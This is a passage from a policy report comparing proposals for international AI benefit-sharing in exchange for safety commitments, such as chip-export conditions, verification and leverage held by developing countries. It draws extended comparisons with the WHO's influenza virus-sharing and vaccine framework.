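The report compares options rather than designing a single agreement with its own enforcer. It recommends starting with low-risk help that needs no grand bargain, such as paying for digital infrastructure and for AI applications that serve development goals.

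### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech about promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would make three commitments:

- regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards meant to prevent catastrophes
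- share the benefits, with the countries that gain most from AI contributing to programmes for the others
- keep high-risk AI systems, and the chips needed to build them, away from countries outside the agreement

Most countries willing to accept all three could join. Members that needed help could choose from subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to take the lead in saying what would attract them, partly because some developing countries feel that similar nuclear programmes fell short of their promises.

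An international body would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Experts from the body and from other member countries would check compliance. A country that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. The threat is serious because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe accepts that the threat would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and did not join.

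Expulsion would also be largely one-sided, because it could hurt a country that receives American technology but would do little to make the United States contribute its share. The American specimen agreements have the same imbalance.

O'Keefe worries about the opposite problem, that a country could collect chips and model weights and then leave the agreement. The benefits therefore have to be valuable to members but not very useful to a country that defects. Giving countries supervised use of a model meets this requirement better than giving them the weights.

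### A licence to buy chips

Belfield would make access to chips the main reward. Countries would regulate large AI training runs, and an International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries followed them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield models the proposal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to countries that do not meet international safeguards.

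The countries that make the chips would enforce the agreement. Belfield thinks this is feasible because there are so few such countries, and because reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start a register of chip owners. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again.

Unlike O'Keefe's benefits, these chips would not be free or subsidised. Permission to buy them is worth a lot to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import them in large numbers, but very little to a country that cannot afford a large data centre. Belfield's agency would also promote access and benefit-sharing, for example by helping countries develop skills and computing infrastructure, but he describes this task in much less detail than the export rules.

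Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together. Participating countries could use the models remotely, or licensed organisations in those countries could hold the weights under strict security. These benefits would go mostly to rich allies that helped pay for the project or supplied chips, energy or scientists.

The plan assumes that frontier AI will continue to need huge numbers of the latest chips. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms could undermine it. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, yet AXR Lab (2026), a technology newsletter, reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is only slightly behind the best American ones. This suggests that a country can lose the right to import chips and still stay close to the frontier. Access to advanced chips may still matter,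 however, because Chinese companies have also used them in data centres abroad.

### Proposals that start from access

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) starts from the risk that billions of people will miss out on AI's benefits. It aims to redistribute some of the economic gains, transfer technology and skills to developing countries, and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety".

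Safety is therefore a limit on what countries can share as well as something recipients might promise in return. If the providers alone decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share, developing countries may suspect them of using safety as an excuse to keep the most valuable technology.

*Voice and Access in AI*, another GovAI paper, also combines wider access with safety checks. It recommends starting with internet connections, education and stronger regional organisations, which would be useful even if governments never agreed on a larger bargain.

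*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, proposes a single treaty covering both AI's benefits and its risks. Framework conventions usually set general goals and leave detailed duties for later agreements. Governments would then have to decide whether countries should accept safety duties before they know what they will receive, the same question that is holding up the Pandemic Agreement.

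### The case for sharing out of self-interest

The United States might share AI's benefits for its own security. It could let an ally use an advanced model not on public sale if the ally protected its data centres and kept dangerous systems from spreading. It could also offer a rival defensive tools, such as protection against cyberattacks, in return for limits on risky AI development that inspectors could verify. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits with its competitors to reassure them that their basic interests were safe.

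A rival would probably want more than money or an account before giving up its own advanced AI programme. It might ask for model weights, or a say in how the United States used its most powerful systems. The United States would then be sharing power as well as benefits, and might well refuse.

Each side would also have to believe the other's promises. They could start with small steps that are easy to reverse, such as limited access to a model in return for a pause in one project. Each could also deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if they broke the agreement. Such measures work only while both sides have something to lose. A country that gained an overwhelming economic or military advantage from AI could break its promises and lose little.

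Paying countries to slow down AI development could also encourage others to speed up so that they can be paid to slow down too. Mike Leavitt made a similar argument in 2008 against letting countries charge for viruses.

### Vague promises

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that people still disagree about what "sharing" and "benefits" mean. A government can support benefit-sharing without accepting that it owes anyone anything. O'Keefe concedes that nobody is close to knowing what a fair and attractive system would look like.

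Neither Chips for Peace nor the Secure Chips Agreement specifies how much money, computing power or model access a country would get, whereas the WHO's influenza contracts commit each vaccine maker to a percentage of its production. Governments may also be unable to promise benefits that belong to private companies, and Clare and colleagues expect some companies to resist giving up valuable resources or profits.

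Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who organised France's 2025 AI summit, called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Neither proposal made the money conditional on safety commitments.

AI changes quickly, which is one reason to avoid promising fixed amounts. A country promised 10,000 chips might receive them after they were out of date. A percentage of companies' revenue or computing capacity would adjust as the technology changed, much as the WHO's share of vaccine adjusts to production.

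### Dependence on the provider

A country that builds its public services around a foreign model could be in serious trouble if it lost access. Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise could leave it more vulnerable than before. The terms could also stop it from becoming more independent, for example by requiring it to use the provider's cloud computing or forbidding it to develop competing models.

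The technology may also suit its new users badly. The National (2026), a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, notes that some facial recognition tools work less well on darker skin, and that translation software performs poorly on widely spoken languages that are scarce in its training data. It warns that exported AI could turn people into "consumers of a technology that does not really serve them".

T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper by think tanks that advise the G7 governments, recommends giving countries binding access rights, along with contract clauses that keep services running during a disruption. It also suggests shared infrastructure and smaller models that need less computing power.

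These protections would make the benefits more reliable for recipients but the safety conditions harder to enforce. A country could break its commitments and keep a benefit that the provider can never withdraw, but it would be unwise to rely on one that the provider can withdraw at will. One compromise might be to let an independent body decide whether a country had broken its commitments. If it had, the provider could withhold new models but would have to keep existing services running long enough for hospitals and other users to switch.

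### Benefits as a tool of rivalry

Wiaterek and Snoeij compare AI benefit-sharing to foreign aid that powerful countries use to gain influence. They worry that it will push developing countries to choose between the United States and China and make those two even more powerful. Dennis and colleagues also expect leading states to ask for diplomatic support, or for help in keeping technology from their competitors, so a safety condition could turn into a demand for political loyalty.

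Some American policy advice supports this concern. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, urges the US government to help other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that they will want less frontier computing power of their own. People in those countries might benefit greatly from the applications, but their governments would remain dependent on the United States.

Rivalry can also help recipients, since a country with two possible suppliers can ask for more. O'Keefe expects that Chips for Peace would have to be generous because China might offer technology with fewer restrictions. But the suppliers might compete by dropping their safety conditions.

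Some countries may not need an offer. Clare and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling. Moonshot said in July 2026 that it would publish Kimi K3's weights. A country that can download a good model for free has little reason to accept conditions for using a slightly better one, although it would still need the computing power to run the free model.

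### What governments have offered

None of the main government initiatives announced by early December 2026 offers countries a share of AI's benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on November 30 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announced plan includes both safety and benefits but does not make one a condition of the other.

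China has made shared benefits one of the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative, which promises poorer countries infrastructure and access to AI products. In July 2026, 29 countries met in Shanghai to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China leads. A short commentary by AXR Lab describes the organisation as a deliberate counterweight to the United States and Europe. The commentary mentions no safety rules that members must accept, but a piece this short is weak evidence of what the organisation's charter requires.

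The United States has made offers with different aims. In 2024 it pledged $100 million to a partnership that would help developing countries build skills and get access to AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to reduce other countries' reliance on technology from America's adversaries. AI has also become part of wider American diplomacy. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026.

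The conditions in American chip controls mostly concern national security. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a rule, due to take effect in May 2025, that would have divided the world into three groups. Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes could not have bought advanced chips, and most others would have been in between. A country's group depended mainly on its relations with the United States, not on how well it regulated AI. The Trump administration dropped the rule that month. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a newer rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

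The American data centre partnerships in the Gulf come closer to a conditional bargain. CNAS recommends that the United States continue them with security measures. These could make theft of a dangerous model less likely, but their stated purpose is to stop Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from overtaking the United States in computing power.

The European Union offers a different reward for safety, which is access to its market. *International Agreements on AI Safety* points out that the EU's AI Act keeps out systems that break its rules. KEI's proposal for vaccines would use market access similarly. But the EU's condition applies to companies that want to sell AI, not to countries that want a share of its benefits.

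### Proposals from and for developing countries

Proposals made with developing countries in mind tend to ask for access without offering safety commitments in return. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) collects ideas from experts from richer and poorer countries who attended a workshop before India's February 2026 AI summit. It suggests that India, which built a widely used public payment system, could host shared AI models and provide computing credits to partner countries. The shared tools would have safety standards built in from the start. Developing countries would also lead a review of the harms and benefits they had seen from AI.

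*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) surveys declarations by the African Union, the BRICS countries and others. These declarations call for fairness, inclusion and help with building skills, but do not offer safety commitments in exchange. Governments without frontier AI companies may doubt that they have a commitment worth offering. They may also feel entitled to a share of the benefits without giving anything in return.

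Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that some developing countries could use their market power to demand better terms. India is OpenAI's second-largest market and the largest market open to the big technology companies. It could ask for access to frontier models and help building its own, and other countries could bargain alongside it.

### Comparisons with pathogens

Belfield compares AI benefit-sharing with the Nagoya Protocol and the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safe handling of genetically modified organisms. He reads both as deals in which developing countries provide genetic resources or biosafety in return for benefits. In AI, the counterpart to genetic resources might be the human writing and images used to train models. The counterpart to biosafety would be preventing AI misuse, which could harm rich countries even if it began in a poor one.

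Wiaterek and Snoeij are more pessimistic, saying that developing countries have usually failed to get the benefits of research on their genetic resources, including pandemic products. This fairly describes much of the record, but it omits the PIP Framework, under which companies have paid the WHO hundreds of millions of dollars.

Other proposals draw on global health, but not on the trade of samples for vaccines. The Oxford workshop's paper cites patent pools, which let several manufacturers make a medicine under shared licences, as a model for letting more countries use AI techniques. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh look to the International Health Regulations for ways to share warnings and respond quickly when an AI danger spreads.

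Belfield makes his comparison in a footnote and does not say what developing countries could withhold if the benefits never came. He calls for more research into what bargaining power they might have.

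## Where the pathogen comparison holds for AI and where it fails

In 2007 Indonesia had viruses that richer countries urgently wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. A country without a leading AI developer has no obvious equivalent to offer. Most of the comparisons below are inferences from the influenza record, and points from the AI literature are attributed by name.

The influenza record is most useful for thinking about developing countries that might join an accord led by countries with advanced AI. Mutual restraint between the United States and China is a separate case because both can build advanced AI themselves.

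### What countries without leading AI developers could withhold

Rich and poor countries want different things from AI, so a trade is possible in principle. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh find that the leading countries tend to care most about breakthroughs, competitive advantage and security, while developing countries put access, skills and local uses first.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looks at places that host no frontier developer. Their governments cannot regulate how a company builds a model, but their markets and rules give them some influence over how companies deploy it. They could also withhold several kinds of help. The table's ratings are judgements based mainly on how hard each kind of help would be to replace.

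| What a country could withhold | Could anyone else supply it? | Likely leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Policing of AI misuse on its territory | No | Real, but hard to use as a threat |
| Refusal to host unregulated developers | No, because one willing host is enough | Limited while developers need imported chips |
| Reports of AI incidents | Often, from AI companies or other victims | Usually weak |
| Data | Often | Strong only for rare data that needs constant updating |
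| Minerals | Depends on who mines and refines them | Strong for a few countries |
| Sites and energy for data centres | Usually | Moderate, and greater if energy runs short |
| Political support for the rules | Yes, for any one country | Weak alone, stronger for a large group |

Police cooperation is the closest AI equivalent to Indonesia's virus samples. If criminals in one country use a downloaded model to attack hospitals abroad, only that country's police can arrest them. But a government that let the criminals carry on to get better terms would endanger its own hospitals and could face sanctions. Indonesia's threat was easier to carry out because it only had to keep samples in a freezer. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that a country dependent on a much stronger partner would probably defeat its own purpose by withholding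 help outright.

A government could more plausibly do too little. It might leave its cybercrime unit short of staff, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was unwilling to do more or lacked the money, much as they do with outbreak surveillance. Paying for the unit would help in either case.

A country's refusal to host unregulated developers looks valuable because a company trying to escape regulation needs only one country to take it in. Belfield proposes denying advanced chips to countries without certified safety rules. Chip suppliers could then block an unregulated project without offering the host country benefits in return for its cooperation. Nobody had a similar way to stop H5N1 from infecting people in Indonesia. But if developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips, a country's refusal to host them will matter more.

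One country's incident reports could give others early warning of a new scam or attack. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that harms in developing countries, such as disinformation campaigns and biometric surveillance, are poorly documented. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can see much of the misuse directly, and an attack that crosses borders leaves evidence in several places. Similarly, no single government controlled the samples in the 2026 hantavirus outbreak. Reports would be harder to replace when attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, because the developer has no record of what they did.

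A country can get more leverage from its data by keeping control of it. In March 2026 Ukraine offered allies millions of drone videos and other battlefield data for training AI. Partners can train models on the videos but cannot take them away, and the war keeps producing new ones. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that this continuing flow gives Ukraine a stronger position than a single handover would. Countries that supplied influenza samples had a similar advantage because the virus kept changing. Few developing countries have anything as rare to offer, and some have given up control of what they do have. The *Letter to Secretary Rubio on Health Data Sharing Agreements with African Countries* (2026), which Senator Raphael Warnock published, complains that some American agreements require direct log-in credentials to sensitive national data systems.

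Minerals may have helped Zambia get better terms for its health aid. But a country that mines an ore does not necessarily control the finished material. China has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity to refine rare earths, according to Just Security. The Gulf states have cheap energy for data centres, and countries such as Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates for them. Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030 and might give countries outside the United States and China their greatest potential leverage, but most of the countries it names are already rich.

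Paying for AI with minerals or energy is also a problem, because a government that gives copper in return for computing power has made no safety commitment. If the country has plenty of copper but little capacity to enforce safety rules, the provider may take the copper and drop the safety conditions.

The comparison may still hold for political support. ICT4Peace (2026) argues that no binding agreement on extreme AI risks will attract broad support unless it also covers access. The Pandemic Agreement offers some evidence for this, but developing countries have a veto there because of the rule about its annex. In AI, a few chip-making countries could start restricting exports without asking them, though broad support would make the restrictions fairer and probably easier to enforce.

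The comparison with Indonesia fails for most developing countries acting alone. Richer countries have the most leverage, such as the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. Developing countries would have more leverage as a group, especially over policing and political support, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal, as countries that supply pathogens are.

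### Shared AI can add to the danger

In a trade over AI, the shared benefit may itself be dangerous. In the influenza trade, the dangerous item is the virus, which goes to specialised laboratories, and the benefit is vaccines. A vaccine given in Jakarta does not endanger people in Atlanta, and it may protect them by slowing the spread of the disease. The AI benefit would also go to many more places than the virus does.

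Dennis and colleagues describe two ways sharing could add to the danger. More people could misuse advanced models, for example to develop biological weapons, and the harm might be worst in poorer countries, which have less money to respond. More developers could also reach the frontier and feel pressure to skip safety tests to release products sooner. They cite theoretical models in which sharing technology with a lagging country encourages it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. They conclude that the harm could outweigh the benefits.

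The risk of spreading dangerous capabilities depends on what countries share. Cash does not directly spread them, although a government could spend it on chips. If a country rents computing power, the provider can check whether anyone is using it to train a high-risk model. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can retrain the model to get around its safeguards. Published weights are also the benefit a recipient could rely on most.

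The closest equivalent to a vaccine may be AI that defends computers. In 2017 malicious software spread to more than 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England. Because such software crosses borders, repairing a flaw in one country can reduce the danger in others. In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the group consisted of 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and Anthropic had offered it to the EU, but most governments had none.

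This resembles the unequal distribution of vaccines, but there was a better reason for it, since anyone who can use such a model to find a flaw may also be able to exploit that flaw. A provider could reduce the danger by sharing repairs instead of the model. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching the many flaws its models find. Many countries might therefore gain more from engineers who can install the repairs than from access to the model, just as vaccines are of little use without nurses to give them.

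Some safety work is harder to share. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures also make AI more capable, or require advanced AI to carry out. The comparison with vaccines holds for software repairs and some other defensive products, but it fails for the most capable general-purpose models. This is a serious limitation because access to those models is what many countries would most want.

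### Private companies and their governments

The two bargains are most alike in who has to deliver the benefits. Private companies make the vaccines and the AI systems, and their governments can stop them from supplying other countries.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding but said the company was complying. Access returned on July 1, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

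An international supply contract might not have helped. Early influenza contracts excuse a company when an embargo or other government action stops it from delivering, and an AI company would probably ask for a similar clause. Recipient countries would therefore need commitments from both the company and its government. Marsden and Mazur recommend the same for pandemic vaccine.

Companies may also change their minds about sharing benefits as their products become more valuable. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, originally capped its investors' returns and planned to send anything above the cap to a non-profit organisation. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it later planned to drop this structure to attract investors. They also discuss the "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A company gives up little by promising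 this while such profits are unlikely, but keeping the promise would be expensive once they arrive, so it would need to be legally binding from the start.

Influenza companies have paid the WHO reliably, but they need new strains from its network every year. No international body controls anything that AI companies need as regularly. Access to customers might provide leverage instead. A group of large countries could require AI companies to sign a benefit-sharing contract before selling there, much as KEI proposes for vaccines. Small countries could join the group but could not exert this leverage alone.

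### Promises for a crisis and access every day

Influenza companies have had supply contracts with the WHO for more than a decade, but nobody yet knows whether they would deliver in a pandemic. The main promise of the PABS system also falls due only in a pandemic. An AI agreement would have an advantage here, because a country promised the use of a model would find out on the first day whether it had access. The two sides could then trade in small steps, such as three months of access for three months of compliance, so neither would have to trust the other for long.

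The provider can also cut off access at any time. Steckler and Winter-Levy compare this with dependence on imported oil or weapons, which a country can store or gradually replace. A country cannot stockpile access to a model that runs on somebody else's computers. They add that the Trump administration has already linked access to American AI to unrelated trade demands. In June 2026, foreign customers also lost access for reasons that had nothing to do with their own governments' conduct. A safety condition cannot encourage good behaviour if countries that behave well lose access anyway.

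Some AI promises would still have to be kept during a crisis. In a large cyberattack, a country would want the best defensive model at the same time as the provider's own government and customers. Chatham House warns that siding with the United States or China does not guarantee access to the newest models at such a moment. Copying software costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips, which could be scarce. An emergency promise about AI would then have the same weakness as a promise of pandemic vaccines, because a government could serve its own people first.

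### Checking that each side complies

A government can hide an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases for a while, and a late report may only mean that its laboratory is slow. A very large AI project should be easier to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that inspectors could verify limits on such projects because such projects require thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

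Belfield points out that many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules. Belfield also describes a way to check data centres without seeing what their customers are doing. Auditors would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be running an undeclared project.

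*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI chips. Seven include a register of chip locations, six would track production, and three would inspect the factories. These are plans rather than working systems. Better algorithms could also make it easier to hide a dangerous project among ordinary ones.

Most developing countries have few advanced chips to register. They would more likely promise to police misuse or report incidents, and both are about as hard to check as outbreak reporting because nobody knows how many cases a government should have found. An accord could instead measure compliance by steps a government controls, such as passing the required law, staffing a cybercrime unit or answering requests from foreign police. These steps would not prove that misuse had fallen, but a government could complete them even if criminals kept trying to misuse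 AI.

Recipients have to check the provider too. The WHO can count doses of vaccine, but an AI company could technically keep its promise while supplying a slower or older model. A contract could require the company to give foreign users the same version on the same day as its customers at home. The recipient could then run identical test questions through both versions and compare the answers. But this test would not reveal a special version that the company reserved for its own government.

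### When a country would accept

A simple calculation shows how these problems combine. The condition and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the AI literature. A country accepts an accord if

chance of delivery × benefit > cost of its commitment + value of its outside option.

The benefit is what the accord would add to the AI the country could use without joining. The outside option is a rival offer the country would have to turn down to join.

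Suppose an accord offers a country AI services worth $100 million a year, and its government thinks there is an 80 percent chance of getting them. New safety laws, inspectors and police would cost $30 million. A rival supplier offers services worth $40 million with no safety conditions. The accord is worth $80 million on average, against $70 million for the cost and the lost rival offer, so the country joins. Each of the other rows in the table changes one number from this starting case:

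| Change | Expected benefit | Cost plus outside option | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | $80 million | $70 million | Join |
| The chance of delivery falls to 60 percent | $60 million | $70 million | Refuse |
| The provider cuts its offer to $60 million because another country can supply the same help | $48 million | $70 million | Refuse |
| The rival raises its offer to $60 million | $80 million | $90 million | Refuse |

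If a country doubts that the provider will deliver, the provider can pay part of the benefit early. Suppose it pays $50 million at the start and the country still sees only a 60 percent chance of getting the other $50 million. The package is then worth $80 million on average, and the country joins. The provider's total commitment stays the same, but it now risks losing the first $50 million if the country breaks its commitments. Suerie Moon's proposal to fund the PABS system from the beginning would shift some of the risk in the same way.

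The problem is harder to fix when a country's contribution is replaceable, because the provider has no reason to improve its offer while someone else will accept less. The country would have to agree on common terms with the other possible suppliers, and any of them could still accept less.

Dependence on the provider can also change the decision. Suppose losing access would cost the country $60 million because its hospitals had stopped using their old systems. A 20 percent chance of losing access lowers the accord's value by $12 million, to $68 million, so the country refuses.

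Rival offers are already appearing. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group meant to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things needed for AI. China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding members include Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global (2026). These groups show how countries might compare offers, though neither is a safety accord of the kind in the example.

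Kazakhstan has joined both groups. In August 2026 The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report on a draft American letter telling 35 countries that they could not join both. It is not known whether the United States sent it. If a country can accept both offers, neither is an outside option to the other, and the country in the example would need only $30 million of expected benefit to join. A provider that forces countries to choose therefore raises the benefit they need before they will accept its offer.

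Freely downloadable Chinese models reduce what the accord adds, because a country can use them whether or not it joins. That alternative may become more limited. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but online access alone would be less dependable than having the weights. Two companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, completed a registration process for releasing models openly abroad.

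The calculation leaves out the safety the accord would produce. One country's participation may make little difference to its own safety, so it could stay out and still benefit from other countries' restraint. Blomquist and colleagues identify such free-riding as a reason countries and companies may invest too little in AI safety. The calculation also leaves out fairness. A provider that looked only at material gain would have expected Indonesia to accept an offer of all the vaccine it needed in 2007, but by Supari's account Indonesia turned it down because it wanted different rules for everyone.

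### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China needs the other to give it advanced AI. Each would mainly want the other to stop developing something dangerous, and would want a way to check that it had stopped. This is closer to arms control than to trading viruses for vaccines.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the major powers would need enough trust to agree on mutual verification. They could begin by telling each other where their large data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. This would prepare for inspections and help each judge whether the other was close to building a catastrophically dangerous system. The paper warns that the chance for verification could disappear if governments lose track of chips or if developers no longer need so much computing power.

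The influenza record offers little guidance here. China withheld H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year, although both countries had accepted the PIP Framework. This shows that a common framework can fail between rivals, but a virus sample is much less to give up than a country's most valuable technology. Dennis and colleagues mention a more useful precedent, in which the United States shares data on objects in space with China and other countries to prevent satellite collisions. Each side gains from the other's safety despite their distrust, and neither has to give up a satellite.

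An agreement between the two could still change what developing countries are offered. If both attached the same safety conditions to their AI, the country in the example would lose its $40 million alternative. At an 80 percent chance of delivery, it would then join for an offer of just over $37.5 million, compared with $87.5 million before. More countries might accept safety commitments, but they would probably receive much less in return.
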